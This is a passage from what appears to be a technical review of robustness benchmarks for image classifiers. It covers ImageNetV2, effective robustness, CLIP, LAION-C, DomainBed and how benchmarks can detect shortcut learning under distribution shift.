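Most of these sets use plain accuracy as the score. Where a set has fewer than 1,000 classes, the fair comparison is with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes. The figures for ObjectNet cover only the classes it shares with ImageNet.

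### New photographs from the same source

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and showed them to paid workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who said it belonged to its class is its selection frequency. The team then chose ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

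Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points for nearly every network. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a well-known early network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point of the drop.

Each point that networks gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. This is evidence against an obvious explanation for the lower scores on the new set, which is that researchers had spent years tuning networks to do well on the same 50,000 images. If that tuning had inflated the scores of newer networks, their advantage should have shrunk on fresh images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every network's score by the same amount.

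They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and made two more versions to test this. Using only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7 reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the most frequently selected images, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

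This shows how much the choice of images matters, but it doesn't fully explain the original drop. The main version had an average selection frequency of 0.73, slightly above the old set's 0.71, so by this measure it should have been no harder. One possible reason it was harder is that ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's selection frequency. A larger group would have accepted some of the images at a lower rate than the seven in ten recorded.

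The images are also harder only for networks. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets. Recht and colleagues suggest small objects, photo filters and odd poses as possible causes, but didn't test them.

### Accuracy on the line

The ranking of networks hardly changed on ImageNetV2. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same regularity across more than 3,000 models and several kinds of distribution shift. In many cases, plotting out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy gave an almost exactly straight line. For 219 networks on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks.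 Training for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved a model along the same line.

The pattern was weaker for some shifts, including random noise added to CIFAR-10 images and tumour slides from a new hospital. Researchers also disagree about whether such a line rules out shortcuts.

The fit is best on the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy α with z = Φ⁻¹(α), where Φ is the normal probability from the worked model. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. Going from 97.7% to 99.9% is therefore about as large a step on this scale as going from 50% to 84%.

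Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A network with skill s classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Its accuracy on the whole set is then

α = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

For two test sets, numbered 1 and 2, eliminating s gives

z₂ = u z₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

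All networks fall on this line. A harder second set makes v negative, and a more varied one makes u less than 1. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not the true explanation. It assumes that a single number describes a network's skill on both sets. A network that avoided a shortcut used by all the others would break that assumption and lie above the line if the shortcut failed in the second set.

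### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call the height above the line effective robustness. If acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy after the shift, then

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where β is the accuracy that the line for ordinary networks predicts.

The two networks mentioned above are enough to draw a rough line for ImageNetV2. On the probit scale, the best network goes from 0.950 to 0.589 and AlexNet from 0.164 to −0.151. The slope is

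u = (0.589 + 0.151) / (0.950 − 0.164) = 0.941,

and v = 0.589 − 0.941 × 0.950 = −0.305.

EfficientNet-L2, a network trained with 300 million additional images, scored 88.32% on ImageNet, or 1.191 on the probit scale. The line predicts 0.941 × 1.191 − 0.305 = 0.816, or 79.3%. The network scored about 80.8%, so its effective robustness is 1.5 points. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 ordinary networks, using the similar logit scale, and got 1.1 points. By their estimate, the extra images reduced the drop from an expected 8.6 points to 7.5. An effect this small depends noticeably on how one fits the line.

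High effective robustness isn't always useful, because a method can raise it while lowering accuracy on both test sets. On sets of nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a method produces.

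Across 204 networks, most methods designed to improve robustness had little or no effect on natural shifts. Training on more varied data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Training on smaller or larger random samples of ImageNet did not change effective robustness, which suggests that the source of the images matters more than their number.

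### Artificial corruptions

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, altered the original test images in 15 ways, such as motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the score compares a network's errors with AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

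CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

A network can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate overall. Suppose that in fog, averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 80% of images wrong and a newer network gets 56% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is the ratio of the two, 70%. But on clear images AlexNet already gets 43.5% wrong and the newer network only 24%. Fog therefore adds 36.5 points to AlexNet's error rate and 32 to the newer network's, a ratio of 88%. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this second ratio the relative corruption error. By that measure, networks had barely improved between AlexNet and ResNet.

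The score also stops measuring robustness to unfamiliar corruptions if a network was trained on similar ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the benchmark's own corruptions but allowed training on other distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some training methods did well only because their altered images resembled those in ImageNet-C.

Robustness to corruptions is also only weakly related to robustness on new photographs. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between networks' effective robustness to corruptions and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05.

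### Drawings and unusual poses

The images in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch lack much of the texture of photographs. A high score on them can mean that a network recognises objects by their shape, or that it saw many drawings in training. The second explanation is unlikely for networks trained only on ImageNet. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are drawings or other renditions.

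One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because the drawings in ImageNet-R lack many of the faint patterns that such networks ignore. The benefit doesn't extend to every shift. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on a fresh sample of CIFAR-10 images, it fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks.

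ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, such as a chair lying on its side. Pose and background change together, so the overall score can't show whether a network failed to recognize the chair because it relied on the usual background or because it had never seen a chair from that angle. Some labels are also doubtful, but Taori and colleagues note that a large drop in accuracy remained after another researcher accounted for this.

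### Photographs that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so the same network scores close to zero on it by design.

When a test set contains only one network's mistakes, a second network with the same ordinary accuracy can look far more robust because it makes different mistakes. Suppose each network gets 24% of all photographs wrong, including 16% that both get wrong. On a test set of the first network's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second scores 8/24, or 33%. Using the second network's mistakes instead would reverse the scores.

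Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. The drop on ImageNetV2 was smaller to begin with but shrank slowly. Taori and colleagues compare ImageNet-A to Swag, a language test whose makers had filtered its questions against existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag appeared, and a new one reached 86% two months later. A low score on a filtered test can therefore reflect the network used for filtering more than the difficulty of the images.

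### A watermark that suggests "carton"

ImageNet-W is the only one of these sets aimed at a single known shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many training images of cartons had a Chinese watermark across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton images in the test set had one. The team made ImageNet-W by adding a similar watermark to every image in the test set.

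ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of this drop comes from the watermark covering part of the object, rather than from its link with cartons. The network's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so many of the new mistakes were probably predictions of other classes.

The carton images provide a cleaner test. A watermark should, if anything, make them harder to recognise, but ResNet-50's accuracy on them rose by 40 points when one was added. This measure is coarse, because each class has only 50 test images and each image therefore counts for two points.

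### CLIP's smaller drops

The networks in all these results had been trained on ImageNet or adapted to it. OpenAI then tested CLIP, which can classify photographs without any ImageNet training (called zero-shot classification). CLIP compares each photograph with a written description of every class and chooses the best match.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the other sets, far more than any earlier method had.

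Radford and colleagues then trained a new final layer for CLIP on ImageNet. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but its average accuracy on the other sets fell slightly. Among those sets, it improved clearly only on ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, and it lost 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. One would expect this if the new layer had learned cues peculiar to how ImageNet's images were collected. The researchers raised that possibility but said they couldn't confirm it.

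Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for zero-shot CLIP. For an ordinary network, only ImageNet matches the training distribution. CLIP learned from images and text from the web, which may include drawings as well as photographs, so a small difference between its scores on ImageNet and the other test sets doesn't show that it copes well with unfamiliar images.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its use of captions, its training method and its training images. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by training CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs. Both kinds showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted test sets, and neither came close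 to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Captions and the training method therefore couldn't explain CLIP's advantage by themselves, and the choice of images became the most likely cause. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) reopened the question of whether captions also help.

### Training without drawings

An earlier study had removed web images from CLIP's training set if they closely resembled the test images, and found that CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that the training set still contained at least 11 million drawings and other renditions that differed from the test images in content but had a similar style.

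The team therefore removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers, which then sorted about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They kept only the images classified with the highest confidence, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The test sets were mixed too. A sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, for example, included 22 photographs and 119 ambiguous images. The team cleaned the test sets in the same way.

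They then trained the same CLIP design on different selections of 57 million images:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set had none. Their absence caused the drop, since adding clear renditions to the photographs was enough to restore the score (second row). The first and third rows alone would leave some doubt about the cause, because the filter also removed the ambiguous images.

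These models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, and the experiment can't prove that larger ones would behave the same way. But the loss was about as severe with 57 million training images as with 4 million. 17.8% is still far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes, so CLIP did generalise to some extent.

The result explains only part of CLIP's advantage. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as the one trained on random web images, so drawings in the training data can't explain CLIP's scores on these test sets. Web photographs may show more unusual poses and places than ImageNet does, but the team didn't test whether removing such photographs reduces robustness.

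Web images can supply shortcuts as well as variety. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION too. CLIP models lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet-W overall, but adding the watermark raised their accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, or six to eight images. The probability of "carton" on these images rose by 12 to 14 points for the two CLIP models trained on LAION but by less than 2 for OpenAI's own, so the evidence that OpenAI's model relies on the watermark is weak.

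### New distortions for web-trained models

Li, Klein and colleagues easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures in LAION that resembled those in ImageNet-C, so a good ImageNet-C score may no longer show that a model can handle new kinds of distortion. For their own benchmark, LAION-C, they designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small photographs, and another covers it with stickers cut from other images. They grouped the classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", so that they could compare models with people. A model's score is its average accuracy over the six distortions, each at five intensity levels.

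The table shows the overall score and the scores for three of the distortions. "Glitched" images have shifted strips and colours, and "checkerboard" images have alternating light and dark squares.

| Model or person | LAION-C | Glitched | Checkerboard | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (best model) | 67.5% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 57.8% | 68.2% | 98.6% | 22.4% |
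| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 38.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 7.0% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 29.1% |

The best models did better overall than the best people, unlike earlier networks on earlier distortions. The comparison is limited because the 19 participants saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. Each participant also saw just two of the distortions, so the "best person" combines the best results of several people.

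Despite the overall lead, results also varied widely between distortions. People were slightly ahead on the tiled and glitched images, while models were far ahead on stickers, which at the highest level cover about 92% of the object. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that models identify such images partly from the visible background. If so, this part of a robustness test rewards relying on background, which Waterbirds penalises. They also suggest that models like EVA benefit from a training method that hides parts of images, which would make stickers more familiar than intended.

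The distorted images in LAION-C still contain a lot of usable information. Training a large CLIP-based model on the same distortions raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on tiled images and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images redrawn with short vertical lines. The LAION-C team therefore asks developers not to train on the dataset, except to analyse it.

By 2025 the best models scored about 90% on ImageNet, and scores on the older robustness sets were bunched near the top, but scores on LAION-C still varied widely. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their successors in 2026 are much stronger, so the table probably understates what general-purpose models can now do. Newer scores will be harder to interpret, because LAION-C has been on the web since 2025 and its distortions may have entered training data, as blur and noise did before them.

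## Camera-trap and tumour-slide benchmarks: do they test for shortcuts?

The ImageNet re-tests use new pictures of the same kinds of object. Other benchmarks test a model on data from a new place, such as a camera in a different valley or a hospital that supplied no training data. Researchers use them to judge methods for preventing shortcut learning, but disagree about whether they contain shortcuts that fail in the new place.

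### Animals at new camera locations

A camera trap is a camera fixed in the wild that takes pictures when it detects heat or movement. Biologists often install hundreds of them, so a classifier has to work at locations it wasn't trained on. To test this, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, built a dataset of 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as coyotes and birds.

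Fixed cameras make shortcuts likely because the background hardly changes and each location has its own mix of species. If most pictures from one camera show coyotes, a classifier can learn to predict "coyote" from the rocks and bushes in the background.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a network on camera-trap images taken on even days at ten locations. It then tested the network on images from odd days at the same locations and on images from nine new locations.

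| Images | Error rate at known locations | Error rate at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Errors more than doubled at new locations even when Beery and colleagues cropped away most of the background, so a background shortcut can't explain the whole increase. Cropping halved the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, but it also makes the animal easier to find, so the smaller gap doesn't show how much of the increase the background caused. Lighting, camera angle or the type of flash could account for the rest. The overall mix of species was similar at known and new locations, so the team thinks it probably wasn't the cause.

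A new camera-trap location replaces the old backgrounds with rocks and bushes that the classifier has never seen, but these don't systematically suggest the wrong animal. This is mostly diversity shift, so the drop in performance is poor evidence of a shortcut.

### Tumour slides and the two suites

Camelyon17 has the same structure. It contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image shows a tumour. Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, so a model trained on images from some hospitals may fail on images from the others.

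The standard version of Camelyon17 is part of WILDS, which *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes as a suite of ten datasets chosen to reflect shifts that occur in real use. Terra Incognita, reduced to four locations and ten classes, is part of the DomainBed suite.

Researchers call each hospital, camera location or style of picture a domain. Domain generalisation means training a model on several domains so that it does well on one it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark because papers on the subject used different datasets, networks and tuning, which made their results hard to compare.

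### Ordinary training matches the specialised methods

DomainBed's first release had nine training methods and seven image datasets, including Terra Incognita, Colored MNIST and PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time and trained on the rest. They used the same network design for every method and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

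The table shows five of the nine methods. CORAL and MMD train a network to compute features whose distribution is similar in every training domain.

| Training | Terra Incognita | Average of seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.2% | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 47.9% | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
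| Group DRO | 47.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, stronger random changes to the training images and careful tuning, and they accept that the older methods might also benefit from these. Similarly, according to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), neither invariant risk minimisation nor a version of CORAL improved on ordinary training on any WILDS dataset.

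The last column of the table shows how much depends on choosing the final model. Every method has settings that someone must pick, such as the strength of a penalty, and DomainBed compares three ways of picking them:

- use held-out images from the training domains;
- leave out each training domain in turn, and take the settings that do best on the missing one;
- use images from the test domain itself.

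Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the last option an oracle and don't consider it a valid benchmark, because real developers have no labelled data from the new domain. It still shows what a method could achieve. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, reaches 70.2% on Colored MNIST this way. They conclude that a method without its own rule for choosing settings is incomplete.

This result doesn't show in the averages. With settings chosen on the test domain, invariant risk minimisation averaged 69.2% accuracy and ordinary training 68.9%. But invariant risk minimisation was 11.7 points better on Colored MNIST and about 1.8 points worse on the other six datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in those six, changing the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. In Colored MNIST that relationship does change, and Ye and colleagues credit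 the dataset with drawing attention to correlation shift in a field that had mostly studied diversity shift.

Later papers report progress on Terra Incognita. The method in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) scored 53.7%, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training. Such gains can shrink when another team repeats the work. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores of 56.4% for the IB-ERM method and 46.1% for ordinary training, but its own team got 50.3% and 49.0%, which cut the lead from 10.3 points to 1.3. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that it is unclear how much of the improvement on these benchmarks comes from better methods and how much from stronger pretrained networks.

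Choosing a model without data from the new domain is still unreliable. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a rule that uses only the training domains to choose among versions of a network saved during training. On average, the rule gave slightly higher accuracy on the new domain than choosing the version that was most accurate on the training domains. But it lowered accuracy in 118 of 540 runs, by at least one point in 76 of them.

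### Do better models do better everywhere?

One explanation for these results is that shortcuts rarely matter in practice. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data from the training distribution are usually more accurate on shifted data too, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If models gained in-distribution accuracy by using shortcuts that fail under shift, some of the best models in distribution should be among the worst on shifted data. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found no such trade-off and advised practitioners to concentrate on in-distribution accuracy.

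Cues A and B, from the first example of a shortcut, help to judge this argument. A is right 90% of the time everywhere, and B 98% in training but 50% in the new setting. Suppose a model follows B on a share t of inputs and A on the others. Its accuracy, in per cent, is

90 + 8t in training,
90 − 40t in the new setting.

Models that differ only in t fall on a downward line, and each point gained in training costs five points in the new setting.

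Now suppose that every model follows B half the time, but that accuracy on cue A ranges from 60% to 90% across models. In-distribution accuracy then ranges from 79% to 94%, and out-of-distribution accuracy from 55% to 70%. The model with the highest in-distribution accuracy also has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy, although every model relies on the shortcut and loses 24 points. An upward line therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because it may only mean that the models differ more in their accuracy on A than in how often they follow B.

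In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) looked for the downward pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. They used ten new seeds for each combination of network and number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, the classifiers with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one.

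Differences in accuracy at the familiar hospitals were small, so the team also trained 24,000 classifiers in sets of 24, penalizing any two in a set that responded to the same features. The accuracy of these classifiers varied much more. Out-of-distribution accuracy often rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then showed how easily a study can miss this pattern. When they plotted only the classifiers trained normally for ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the downward pattern vanished. These classifiers had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely different out-of-distribution accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had already found on this dataset. Studies that keep only the models with the best in-distribution accuracy have a worse problem, because they discard the models that could reveal a trade-off.

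The team found downward patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, but they don't claim to know how common these are. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge of the task and beat all of these classifiers in both settings, so the trade-off is specific to a particular kind of network and training.

A downward pattern doesn't prove a shortcut either. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can together be enough to produce such a pattern.

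### When a new setting can expose a shortcut

Suppose that cue B is right 95% of the time in the new setting, instead of 50%. A model that follows B on a share t of inputs then has an accuracy of (90 + 5t)%. B's link to the label has weakened, but B still beats A, so the model that uses only B scores highest in both settings. A test like this rewards the shortcut, and would penalise it only if B's accuracy fell below A's 90%.

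Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived general conditions of this kind. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains in words that the shortcut's link to the label must reverse in the new setting, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it doesn't meet the conditions, and they prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark does meet them.

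They then audited widely used datasets, including some from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still had accuracy on the line. They conclude that most are misspecified as tests of robustness to shortcuts. This would explain why ordinary training does well in DomainBed, since a method that discards shortcuts gains nothing on a test where they still work. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the team's advice, which is to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line, avoid averaging over datasets, and reconsider how to select models.

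The audit's conclusion is plausible for PACS and Terra Incognita, where the new domain mostly brings unfamiliar images. But an upward line is evidence of misspecification only if the models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut. In the example where every model follows B half the time, the line slopes upward even though B has become useless. Camelyon17 may be a real case of this, since Teney and colleagues saw the downward pattern only when they looked at one network at a time. Even if Terra Incognita is misspecified as a test for shortcuts, it remains a good test of whether a classifier will work at a new camera.

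### Searching for images where better models do worse

A test set can have accuracy on the line overall and still contain many images on which a shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training domains, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
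2. Record which out-of-distribution images each model classifies correctly.
3. Give every image a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the image is in the subset. Choose a target size S.
4. Adjust the weights in small steps to minimise

   corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the subset) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The correlation is computed across models, with accuracies on the probit scale, and the second term keeps the subset close to its target size. The fifth step is to check the correlation on models not used in the search.

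The team used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results and 20% for the final check. They repeated this for many subset sizes and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The table gives the ordinary correlation and the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Test set | Images or comments | Correlation on all of them | Largest subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
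|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (photographs) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
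| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray result is the strongest. The models were trained on four public collections and tested on a fifth, and with a subset of 30,000 images both correlations were −0.99. There is almost no effect to find in PACS, where the subset is tiny and the rank correlation is positive. The rank correlation is also positive for hospital 5, so a few unusual models may be responsible for the other correlation being negative, although the team says its conclusions don't depend on the choice of measure.

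In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include infrared shots and shots of partly hidden bobcats. The pictures left out look more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The team suggests that models use daylight as a shortcut.

### Could any search find such images?

A search through thousands of images will always find some that the weaker models happened to get right and the stronger ones wrong, but chance doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it persisted when new models were tested. It held even when the search used some families of network and the check used others, although this weakened the X-ray correlation. Random subsets of the same size kept roughly the positive correlation of the full set in nearly every case. Subsets of the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, usually had positive correlations too, so unfamiliarity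 alone doesn't produce the effect.

To check whether OODSelect was only finding difficult or mislabelled images, the team also tested the images that the most models got wrong. The correlation on these was usually near zero. This control is less clean for tasks with two classes, because mislabelled images produce a negative correlation without any shortcut. A model that classifies 60% of mislabelled X-rays correctly will match the wrong label on the other 40%, while one that classifies 90% correctly will match it on only 10%. On the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays the correlation was −0.44, which is what some mislabelling would cause. OODSelect reached −0.98 with a subset of the same size, so it must have found more than the hardest images, but wrong labels could still account for part of that correlation.

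The size of a subset is easy to misread. A correlation measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a subset can include many images that make no difference. Consider a weaker and a stronger model on 1,000 images:

| Images | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 600 easy ones | 600 | 600 |
| 300 that favour the stronger model | 150 | 240 |
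| 100 that favour the weaker model | 60 | 30 |
| All 1,000 | 81% | 87% |
| The 600 and the 100 together | 94% | 90% |

The stronger model does worse overall on a subset that covers 70% of the images, yet the weaker model does better on only 10% of them. Likewise, the 77% for chest X-rays is the largest share of the test set one can keep before the pattern fades, and a shortcut may be misleading models on far fewer images.

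These controls make it very unlikely that the subsets are accidents of the search, but there is less evidence about why better models do worse on them, and the cause isn't established. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices. One group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was also more common in the selected X-rays, at 68% against 61% in the full set. The other datasets mostly lack such records, and when the team asked language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, the models gave inconsistent answers. Nobody has yet edited a suspected cue in these images to see whether the predictions change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

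Models such as CLIP, tested without training on these datasets, had positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the subsets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because the models' web training data may have included both the training domains and the selected images, or neither.

### Several shifts at once

A new camera location can change the background, the lighting and the mix of species together. Jeon and colleagues studied such combinations by sampling from datasets that record several attributes of each image. In one, the images are simple coloured shapes and the label is the shape. They could make colour a shortcut by pairing each shape with one colour in training, make one colour rare, or leave one out. They also applied two or three of these changes at once, each to a different attribute. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training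 and test sets, including Camelyon17 and a larger camera-trap collection, and trained over 100,000 models.

Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones. But when one shift was much harder than the others, it caused most of the drop, and adding easier ones made little difference. Methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others. The best overall results came from general-purpose changes to the training images, such as random distortions, rather than from methods designed for a particular shift.

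This result fits DomainBed's finding, but two features of the study's design made it more likely. Jeon and colleagues tuned every method on held-out data from the training distribution, which can't identify a model that has given up a shortcut. And in their example of a shortcut, every square is red and every heart is blue, so the training data contain no exceptions from which a method could learn that colour is misleading. Their finding that improvements carry over between shifts also seems at odds with the city and country cars, where remedies for one shortcut increased reliance on another. The two results don't directly conflict, though, because Jeon and colleagues varied the type of shift across attributes and didn't focus on several shortcuts of the same type.

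The tests also included general-purpose models from 2024 or earlier, such as CLIP and GPT-4o, which did well on the simple datasets but much worse on the complex real ones.

### What a test for a shortcut needs

To test for shortcuts, a benchmark needs a cue that predicts the label in training and that models can detect. In the test set, the cue must mislead often enough that a model does better by ignoring it. The core feature should be as easy to detect in the test set as in training, so that a drop in accuracy suggests the model relied on the cue.

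Researchers can deliberately build a test for shortcuts. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses images of dog breeds in which the link between breed and background is controlled. The simpler version pairs each breed with one background, while the harder version pairs a group of breeds with a group of backgrounds. Real events can also break a link, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for changes such as a pandemic, which can abruptly alter who comes to hospital and why.

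The test images need correct labels, and the results need a separate score for the cases where the cue misleads. Methods that estimate accuracy in a new setting without labels can't replace labelled images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on datasets whose groups have a strong shortcut, which is where a developer would need them most. The comparison should also include models that use the cue to different degrees, even if some have slightly lower in-distribution accuracy.

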